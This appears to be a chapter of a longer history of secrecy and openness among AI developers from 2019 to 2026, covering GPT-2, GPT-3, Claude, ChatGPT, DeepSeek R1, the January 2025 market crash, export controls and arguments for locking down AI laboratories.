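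None of the models includes a public or a legislature, so none includes the alarm effect. The models can estimate how secrecy changes competitors' behaviour, but not how much outside restraint it prevents.

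## AI developers hold back models, 2019 to 2023

In the mid-2010s the leading AI research companies hid very little. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and a new laboratory, OpenAI, was named for openness. One of its founders, Elon Musk, argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it.

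### Which kinds of openness tighten a race

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that whether this openness would be good in the long run depended on what developers were open about.

Bostrom thought that sharing source code and scientific ideas would bring competitors in a race closer together. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. If making a powerful AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a long lead can stop and do it, but in a close race it would probably lose its lead to someone less careful. A safety measure that made the AI much slower would cause the same problem. Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect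 on the overall speed of progress, and he worried more about how close the competitors would be.

He was less sure whether developers should be open about their capabilities. Such openness would help governments and the public prepare, and would help a government judge when to take over a project. Against it, he cited the warning about openness in *Racing to the Precipice*, but that warning holds only under some conditions, so his case against revealing capabilities was weaker than his case against sharing code. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, partly because a developer that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners.

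Bostrom also suggested that a developer might publish freely while advanced AI was far off and become secretive later. The early information would spread anyway, so the developer would lose little by publishing it. But a developer that could stop publishing at any time could not credibly promise to share the final result. OpenAI did roughly what Bostrom described, and said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

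### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the model and showed samples of its writing. The company released a version about a twelfth of the size but withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam.

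OpenAI did not list slowing rivals among its reasons for withholding the full GPT-2 model in 2019, and it admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Anyone with enough computing power knew that such a model could be built and had most of the method.

OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The chip company NVIDIA had also trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters by then.

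Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, was one of the replicators. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the expensive hardware for free, and the final training took about a week. He planned to publish the model on 1 July 2019 unless someone convinced him not to. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to release it.

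Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience with language models, released their copy of GPT-2 in late August. They adapted Grover's code, which came from a similar model whose developers had withheld its larger versions. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again supplied. They argued that so many people could copy GPT-2 that withholding it gave little protection, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

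GPT-2's full capability became public about six months after OpenAI announced it. Several groups could have published sooner but chose not to, and this informal restraint lasted until two students disagreed with it. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. It also found it hard to know whom to contact at other organisations, since the conversations concerned unreleased work.

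OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Others had already published larger models, but OpenAI wanted to complete its plan as a test case, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. By May 2024, the smallest GPT-2 could be trained in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

There is little sign that withholding GPT-2 slowed the race to build larger models. Within six months, NVIDIA was training a model more than five times as large. The delay may have postponed some misuse, but no one had shown that the feared flood of fake text was imminent. Looking back five years later, Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024).

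### GPT-3 and its imitators, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 and later sold access, but did not release the model's files. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied how long others took to build a similar model.

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Published | Compared with GPT-3 |
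|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | About October 2019 | May 2020 | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | About January 2022 | May 2022 | About equal, and a deliberate copy |

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not publish its results for another year. Anyone who relied on published papers would have thought OpenAI's lead over DeepMind lasted 19 months. Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, took almost two years.

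These developers lacked different things. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve as they get larger. They learned both from GPT-3 and then built their own. This resembles the encouragement effect in the models of races, although the doubt was more about whether a huge model would be worth the money than about whether anyone could train one.

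Smaller developers needed more help. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy co-founded, tried to replicate GPT-3 and ended up with a much smaller model. Cottier estimates that copying settings from OpenAI's paper saved the group about a month, but the lack of public training code delayed it by about two months. The same lack of code delayed Meta by only about two weeks. Computing power was the main obstacle. GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million, or $49 million with experiments and failed attempts. Meta's later copy cost less, about $1.7 million, or $6 million with experiments, largely because chips had improved.

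In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier guesses that the news of GPT-3 advanced the work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from that of insider knowledge or the excitement that followed. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that colleagues had begun building larger language models before GPT-3, but that it "did add an organizational push". A researcher at another laboratory thought it had moved competitors forward by about a year. These are informed guesses by a few people, but they agree that the news had an effect.

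OpenAI had tried to limit excitement about GPT-3. Cottier estimates that it delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, not counting the time needed to write it. A senior staff member told another researcher, Toby Shevlane, that the delay was partly a response to fears about advanced AI. "But it's months, it doesn't really count," the staff member said, adding that waiting was stressful because a rival might publish first. OpenAI also played down the achievement in the paper. GPT-3 still caused excitement after people with access posted demonstrations on Twitter.

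Cottier thinks this delay and DeepMind's nine-month delay in publishing Gopher probably both slowed imitation significantly, though he did not calculate by how much. If the news saved Google and DeepMind six months, withholding it for four more months would have postponed that gain. The delay would have had less effect if they had already heard about the model privately, and Cottier suspects that such information sometimes leaked between laboratories.

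### Anthropic keeps Claude back, 2022

Several former senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. By the summer of 2022 the company had only about 50 employees and a capable chatbot, Claude, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, about three months later according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (2024).

In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic first publicly explained its decision to hold back Claude. The company said that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of deploying it. It generally did not publish work on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities. It had since begun to deploy Claude, because the model was no longer as far ahead of what the public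 could already use.

Amodei later emphasized the risk of a race between companies more, telling Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering one. At a Council on Foreign Relations *CEO Speaker Series* event, he said that Anthropic had delayed Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly because it did not want to "kick off a race". According to NDTV, he said again in February 2026 that he had feared an arms race.

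These explanations are compatible, but the later ones came when Anthropic's reputation for caution was helping its business. The 2023 statement is better evidence because it was made closer to the decision. It also gives a fairly clear condition for release: other companies' public models had to come closer to Claude. ChatGPT did much to meet that condition. Anthropic had avoided being the first to show such a model publicly, so it had less reason to wait once OpenAI had done so.

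Some people thought that Anthropic had still released Claude too soon. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, objected that Claude seemed to be ahead of the best public model at its release, and thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up progress by racing each other. Any such lead was brief, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic launched Claude.

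### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

ChatGPT was a chatbot built on an improved version of GPT-3, and anyone could use it for free. Three weeks after the launch, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", because people might start asking chatbots questions instead of using its search engine.

Before ChatGPT came out, Google already knew that such a chatbot was possible. It announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and in 2022 it trained PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try LaMDA in an app. That December, its executives told staff that a mistaken answer would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. They learned from ChatGPT's release how many people wanted a chatbot, and that a competitor was willing to provide one.

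Google then hurried to release AI products. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 that year and had set up a fast track for reviewing whether its AI was fair and ethical. On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

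Google was already testing a chatbot and would probably have released one eventually. ChatGPT led it to act sooner and with less caution. Earlier release dates and faster ethical reviews are signs of a more intense race by the measures used for past races.

### Whether one developer's restraint can slow a race

By holding Claude back, Anthropic could delay the public demonstration only until somebody else made it. OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, so it did not need Claude as an example. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, the scramble might have begun a few months earlier, but it might also have been smaller because few people had heard of Anthropic.

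Szilard faced a similar problem in 1939, when a single team in Paris could end the physicists' secrecy by publishing. Suppose four developers could each release a new kind of AI system, and each has an independent 80% chance of holding back for a year. The chance that all four hold back is about 41%. If one promises never to go first and keeps its promise, the chance rises only to about 51%. In this example, restraint by one developer helps somewhat, but an agreement among all four would help much more.

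Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private may have sped up OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. In November 2023 The Atlantic reported that, before ChatGPT's launch, rumours spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and OpenAI's leaders then told staff to release one within weeks. If this is accurate, OpenAI was reacting to Claude without knowing that Anthropic had decided to hold it back. A public promise by Anthropic to wait might have reassured OpenAI, although it would also have confirmed that Claude existed. The account relies on former and current employees, and OpenAI had its own reasons to release a chatbot, so it is hard to say how much the rumours mattered.

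### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI instead argued that releasing models in small steps would reduce the danger of sudden progress by letting people get used to them. It had made this argument in May 2019, when it called its plan for GPT-2 a "staged release". Pauses between releases would give people time to study each model and discuss its effects before a stronger one arrived. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access, so that outside testers would not fear losing access if they criticised a model.

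In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for a gradual transition to far more powerful AI in an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that this would give the public and governments time to understand what was happening and to make rules, and that developers would learn more about safety from models in real use. On this view, hiding a series of models and then revealing the last one would be the most dangerous course, because it would produce a strategic shock.

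The argument depends on each release being a small step and on people adapting faster than developers build the next model. Staged releases can also fail because of leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the files, but the files leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A larger problem is that a visible step can encourage rivals, as GPT-3 and ChatGPT had done.

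OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, but did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. It spent much of that time testing GPT-4 and making it safer. ChatGPT, which used a weaker model, also made GPT-4 less of a surprise when it came out. But in December 2022, people who were trying to adapt to the most capable AI could not see that OpenAI already had a stronger model.

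Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of releasing it might speed up a race between AI developers. According to the system card, a safety report published with the model, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would both reduce the acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months, and wrote in the system card that it had learned from recent releases that quiet publicity has limited effect when a capability is new and easy to use.

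### What each side could claim by the end of 2023

People who favoured holding models back could cite the reaction at Google and Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 had advanced the largest laboratories by months. They could also argue that short delays had worked, at least for a while. GPT-2 was their weakest case because students copied it with free hardware.

Supporters of gradual release could argue that public models alarmed governments into acting. Perrigo observes that ChatGPT made regulators notice a danger Amodei had worried about for years, and Amodei testified about it to the US Senate in July 2023. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, a form of limited disclosure, and in November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Governments probably wouldn't have done all this in 2023 if every capable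 chatbot had stayed inside a laboratory. But companies had reacted faster than governments, and no country had stopped or slowed the training of larger models.

Developers also became more secretive about their methods. In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers would publish less. When OpenAI began selling GPT-4, its best public model, in 2023, it declined to reveal the model's size, design or training method, citing both competition and safety. In 2019 it had explained how GPT-2 worked, though it withheld the full model. OpenAI again sold a model without explaining how it worked when it released o1 in 2024.

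## DeepSeek's surprise and the response, 2024 to 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Earlier models could write out their reasoning if a user asked, but OpenAI had trained o1 to do it well through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1, a model with similar results in mathematics, and explained how it had trained the model. A week after that, the chip company Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any American company ever had.

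### What rivals could learn from o1

The full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved about a tenth. Graphs in the announcement showed that o1's score rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and also as the model spent longer on each problem.

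OpenAI hid the model's reasoning text and showed users a summary. It wanted to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and did not want to show users text that had not been trained to follow its policies. It also cited "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers still had to pay for the hidden text.

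A rival could learn a good deal from OpenAI's announcement alone. AI researchers already knew that reinforcement learning might improve reasoning, but not whether it was worth a large investment. The graphs suggested that it was, at least over the range OpenAI had tested. The gains were largest in mathematics, coding and science, where a computer can often check an answer, while human judges did not prefer o1-preview for some writing tasks. This pattern hinted that OpenAI had trained the model by rewarding answers that could be checked automatically. OpenAI also wrote that the limits on scaling this method differed substantially from those on ordinary pre-training, which was encouraging for a laboratory short of chips.

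OpenAI had revealed that the capability existed and how strong it was, while hiding most of the method. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the reasoning text, which a rival could have used to train its own model directly.

Other developers followed quickly. DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online in November, and Alibaba and Google released experimental ones before the end of the year. This looks like a strong encouragement effect, but some of these teams had a head start. In early 2024, DeepSeek's researchers had published the algorithm they would later use for R1, in work on mathematical problems, so they would probably have built a reasoning model eventually even without o1. The success of o1 gave them a good reason to try the algorithm on their largest model, though it's unclear how much this changed their plans.

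### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, which started from V3, a general language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. Developers usually begin this stage of training by showing a model worked examples written by people. DeepSeek skipped that step, gave the model problems with known answers, and rewarded it for getting them right.

In each round of training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the correct ones, or ran its code against test cases. It also gave a reward for separating the reasoning from the final answer. The researchers then calculated how well each answer had done compared with the whole group of 16:

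Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, and limited how much the model could change in one round.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, it gets 3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the answers don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

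An older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. DeepSeek's method instead compares answers within a group, so it needs no second model and uses less memory and computing power.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

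To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3 and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. This training reduced the model's mathematical ability, and it scored only 59% on the AIME. More reinforcement learning restored most of the loss. DeepSeek then trained the model on about 800,000 examples of good answers and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. The finished R1 did far better than R1-Zero on a test of following everyday instructions (88% against 25%) but only slightly better on the AIME, where its 79.8% was a little above the score OpenAI had reported for o1 in September. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, below o1's 77.3%.

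DeepSeek published this method along with the model's files, which anyone could download, modify and use commercially. R1 also showed users its full reasoning. OpenAI's secrecy about its method had therefore delayed DeepSeek by about four months at most, and probably less, since training a model takes time even for a developer that knows how. After 20 January 2025, other developers could follow DeepSeek's instructions.

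### The copying allegations

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI had offered no further analysis or confirmation by the time *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) came out in February.

DeepSeek wrote in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly, but it denied adding such text deliberately.

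The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions through intermediaries that hid the source of requests. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported this from a memo seen by Reuters. OpenAI had first raised the matter privately soon after R1's release, according to Taipei Times (2026). Also in February, Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

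Much of this evidence concerns what DeepSeek did after R1. In testimony for the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood claimed that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack in early 2025. That date seems wrong, because DeepSeek was already using an R1 model to improve V3 in December 2024.

OpenAI didn't show o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied it from the model's outputs. R1-Zero's training needed only problems and a way to check the answers. But V3 had to produce some correct answers before reinforcement learning could make them more likely, and text from OpenAI's models may have helped it do so. DeepSeek thinks V3 could make plausible first attempts because its training data contained a large amount of reasoning.

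Imitation is also less useful for long tasks, as Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains. A copy learns from the situations its teacher got into, so it has no guidance after making a mistake of its own. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the chance of at least one in T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has about a 10% chance of making at least one error over ten steps, and a 63% chance over a hundred. A model trained with reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own errors. However, Taboga accepts that copying can still raise benchmark scores, which were most of what outsiders knew about R1.

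It therefore remains unclear how much OpenAI's models contributed to R1. The answer affects the case for withholding a model. If copying helped a lot, OpenAI helped DeepSeek more by selling access to its models than it would have by only announcing them, because a rival can't collect answers from a model it can't use.

### A cost figure published in December

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published almost a month before R1, put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, a figure that later alarmed investors. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

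DeepSeek said plainly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and R1, and was much less than the cost of buying the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used. R1's reinforcement learning added about $294,000 in computing costs to the cost of V3, according to a later peer-reviewed account.

That price was remarkably low, even for a final training run. Llama 3.1 405B, a similar model from Meta, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, about 11 times as many hours as V3, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Much of the saving came from V3's design. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), whereas Llama uses all 405 billion.

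A specialist could check whether DeepSeek's figure was plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million hours of computing, close to what DeepSeek reported. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remarked on V3's tiny budget the day the model came out. DeepSeek's efficiency claims were mostly self-reported, though, and Taboga notes that later analyses questioned them.

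| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces a stronger model, o3, and plans to release a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes the $5.576 million figure |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres |
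| 24 January | Meta announces a much larger budget for 2025 |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17%, and Altman promises to bring releases forward |
| 29 January | OpenAI suggests that DeepSeek distilled its models |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini |

### The crash of 27 January

DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store by Monday 27 January. That day Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value. The previous record one-day loss for a single company was $279 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. Shares in companies that had hoped to sell electricity to data centres fell too. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Constellation Energy was down 20% and Vistra more than a quarter. It also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who called the news "AI's Sputnik moment".

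Investors sold some American AI companies but not others. Between the market closes on 24 and 27 January, an index of chip companies fell 9.1% and Microsoft fell 2.1%, but Amazon barely moved and Meta rose 1.9%. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Amazon and Meta buy enormous numbers of chips, so cheaper AI might save them money. Taboga concludes that investors read R1 mainly as news about how much computing power AI would need.

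The market reacted late. Investors had four full trading days to respond after R1's release, and the cost of V3 had been public for a month. Public attention also peaked a week after the release, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By then, the app's popularity was new information and outsiders had had time to test the model, but the main facts about its performance, price and training were already in public documents.

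The figure of under $6 million covered only the final training run of V3. On the day of the crash, however, McKenna reported it as the cost of developing DeepSeek's new model and compared it with the reported cost of developing o1.

R1 also seemed closer to the frontier than it was. In December 2024 OpenAI had said that o3 solved about 97% of the AIME problems, but it did not release the full model until April 2025. So when DeepSeek roughly matched o1, OpenAI already had a considerably better model. Investors seem to have paid more attention to the models they could try than to the one OpenAI had only announced.

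Event studies, which measure how share prices move around a piece of news, cannot isolate R1's effect. Taboga reports price changes without adjusting them for other news, and many companies were publishing earnings at the time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1's release and its "market recognition" a week later as separate events, but averages returns around 29 events. Still, there was no other obvious reason for such a large fall in the share prices of companies that supply computing power.

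The crash is good evidence that a strategic shock can happen without secrecy. Specialists had read DeepSeek's reports, but investors and officials had not read them or had not understood what they meant. Publishing a result in a technical paper may therefore do little to prepare the people who react to it most strongly.

The case is much weaker evidence of what happens when a developer conceals a lead, because DeepSeek concealed very little and was not in the lead. If it had kept R1 secret, investors would have had no reason to panic that January, but they might have had a larger shock later, or none at all. No one can tell either how long DeepSeek would have taken to build R1 if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

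### OpenAI and Washington respond

On the night of the crash, Altman called R1 impressive, promised much better models and added "we will pull up some releases", The Hill reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later. In December, OpenAI had given the end of January as its target for the model, and on 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman had said it was about two weeks away. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* describes o3-mini as a response to DeepSeek, but the timing doesn't support this.

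DeepSeek probably made OpenAI more open. In late January Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about releasing its models' files. In early February OpenAI began showing users a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning, and in August 2025 it released GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Taboga treats Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models as part of the same American response, but both families existed before R1.

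President Trump told House Republicans on 27 January that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also said cheaper AI could be good for the United States, according to Nolan (2025). Meyer (2025) wrote the next day that the news seemed to have blindsided Trump's administration. Fortune's *How the U.S. could and should respond to DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the government's first reactions gave little idea of what it would do.

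Some governments did act quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app within days of the crash, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. The measures responded to privacy or security concerns and had little to do with how fast anyone developed AI.

American export controls, which limit the chips that companies may sell to China, were more relevant to the race. People drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek about whether the controls worked. Critics could argue that they had failed, because DeepSeek had trained a near-frontier model on the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules. The United States later banned sales of the H800 to China too, in October 2023. Supporters could cite DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that bans on advanced chips were the company's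 problem and that money never had been.

The United States both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports in 2025. On 13 January, a week before R1's release, the Biden administration issued a broad new rule on chip exports. In April the Trump administration began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made to replace the H800. It withdrew the Biden rule in May and agreed in July to let H20 sales resume.

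R1 strengthened the argument for restricting the H20, since reasoning models need a lot of computing power to answer questions and the H20 is well suited to that work. But Biden officials had already considered restricting it, and the reversal of the restriction within three months suggests that trade and Nvidia's sales soon mattered more. It's hard to credit DeepSeek with a lasting change in export controls in either direction.

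### Beijing's embrace

The Chinese government was paying attention to DeepSeek before the crash. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting of experts and business leaders with Premier Li Qiang. On 17 February he joined the heads of China's largest technology companies at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. The American panic probably made him a more valuable guest at this second meeting. Local governments and state-owned companies soon began to use DeepSeek's models.

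The attention seems to have brought restrictions. In late February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, one reaction to a very open release was greater secrecy about the people behind it. DeepSeek kept publishing its models, but its staff knew about failed experiments and unfinished work that the papers left out.

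Competition within China intensified. In February Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Over the following months Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax released strong open-weight models. These companies were already building models before R1, but DeepSeek gave them a published method and a domestic rival to beat.

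### Spending after the crash

American companies spent more after R1's release, as they had already planned to do, which suggests that R1 hadn't convinced them they needed fewer chips. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. Stargate and Meta's new budget came between R1's release and the crash, but companies don't usually make plans of that size within a few days.

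Meta planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, up from just under $40 billion the year before, and it spent about $72 billion. The crash could explain at most part of the extra spending, and rising demand for AI explains it at least as well. Altman also saw no reason in R1 to spend less. On 28 January he argued that demand for AI would keep growing and that companies would need enough computing power to meet it, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI CEO considers Chinese AI model DeepSeek impressive* (2025).

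Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss the day after the crash, and by summer 2025 the company was worth more than before it. Its quarterly revenue nearly doubled from $44 billion in spring 2025 to $82 billion in spring 2026. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it overall. Cheaper models probably did encourage people to use more AI. But reasoning models also generate far more text for each task, so demand for chips might have grown even without DeepSeek.

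Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, show how use grew. The American figures cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Leading American closed models (trillion tokens) | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
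| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

A year after R1, the American companies' share of this market had hardly changed. It fell sharply in the first half of 2026, when developers had many newer open-weight models to choose from. R1 helped start that competition but itself took little of the market, at least on OpenRouter.

The investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were right that DeepSeek had made AI cheaper but wrong to expect that this would reduce demand for chips. Their mistake cost them money but does not seem to have slowed the race, because the companies building data centres kept to their plans.

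Markets reacted differently in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the next Chinese model to cause a similar stir. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, as it had in 2025, but this time investors reacted immediately. Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while Zhipu AI, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, lost 35%. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, so investors had less reason to worry about chip sales and more reason to worry about companies selling similar models. The comparison is rough because the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again and chip shares were already falling.

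By late 2026 R1's performance was no longer impressive, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had become a standard part of training. DeepSeek's speed in following o1 was also less surprising. R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview, close to the average lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026.

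## The dispute over secret internal models, 2025

The panic over R1 concerned a model that anyone could download. In the same year, researchers and former laboratory staff argued about the opposite case, in which a developer builds a model far stronger than any public one and tells almost nobody. Most were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they thought a company might build before 2030. They also expected AI systems to take over much of AI research around that time. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which each system helps build a better one.

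### The case for locking down the laboratories

The best-known argument for secrecy came a year earlier, in June 2024. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that American AI companies guarded their work so badly that they were in effect doing China's research for it. He worried about the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. He also worried about what he called algorithmic secrets, the discoveries that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power.

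Aschenbrenner thought the algorithmic secrets were the more urgent problem. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing these algorithms, and a few years of unpublished progress could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories about threefold.

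Weights would matter more once a model could do AI research by itself. If China stole such a model, it could use it for its own research and erase the American lead, even if it had been far behind. Both countries would then rush through the most dangerous stage of development at the same time. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would allow perhaps six extra months of safety work, while a lead of one to two months would allow none. Bostrom had made a similar argument about sharing source code.

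He proposed that data centres have no connection to outside networks and be guarded like military bases, and that researchers hold security clearances and work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. He thought the strictest measures would need the government's help. A company that slowed its research by 10% to protect its secrets might lose ground to American competitors, but he argued that the country would be better off if all American companies accepted the delay.

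Aschenbrenner cited the secrecy around Fermi's carbon measurement as a precedent and credited it with dooming the German bomb project. He overstated the effect, since Germany also spent very little on the bomb. But the example shows that he mainly wanted to hide methods. A company could follow much of his advice and still say publicly how strong its models were, although researchers who work in guarded buildings seldom discuss their results freely.

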